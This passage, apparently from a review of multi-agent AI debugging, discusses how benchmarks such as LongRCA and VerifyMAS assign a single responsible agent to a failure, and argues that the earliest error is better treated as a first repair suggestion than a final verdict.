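A single label can still be useful if everyone applies the same convention. In LongRCA, as Luo and colleagues describe it, the label goes to the earliest error that leads to the failure and that no agent later corrects. Steps that only pass the error on do not count. The agent that gave an instruction is responsible if the instruction already contains the decisive error, and the recipient is responsible if it departed from a sound instruction. *VerifyMAS* allows several responsible agents, but it also leaves out those that only followed a faulty agent's instructions.

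These rules clearly assign the fault in the three-agent chain to the search agent. They also keep an operator from repairing 1,000 contaminated agents while the ten that started the fault continue to spread it. An engineer with time for only one repair does not need a complete account of the causes, as long as that repair works.

But the earliest error is not always the best place to make the repair. Fixing the search agent prevents one kind of misreading. A price check in the planning agent would catch that misreading, and also a typing error by the supplier or a fault in a future search agent. After contamination, repairing the source may not be enough, because the error can remain in other agents' memories or, as probably happened in the experiments by Barbi and colleagues, in the messages they share.

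The label is therefore more useful as a first suggestion for a repair than as a final judgment. Ma and colleagues use it this way, starting from a single suspected step in each trial and keeping the suggestion only if the reruns support it.
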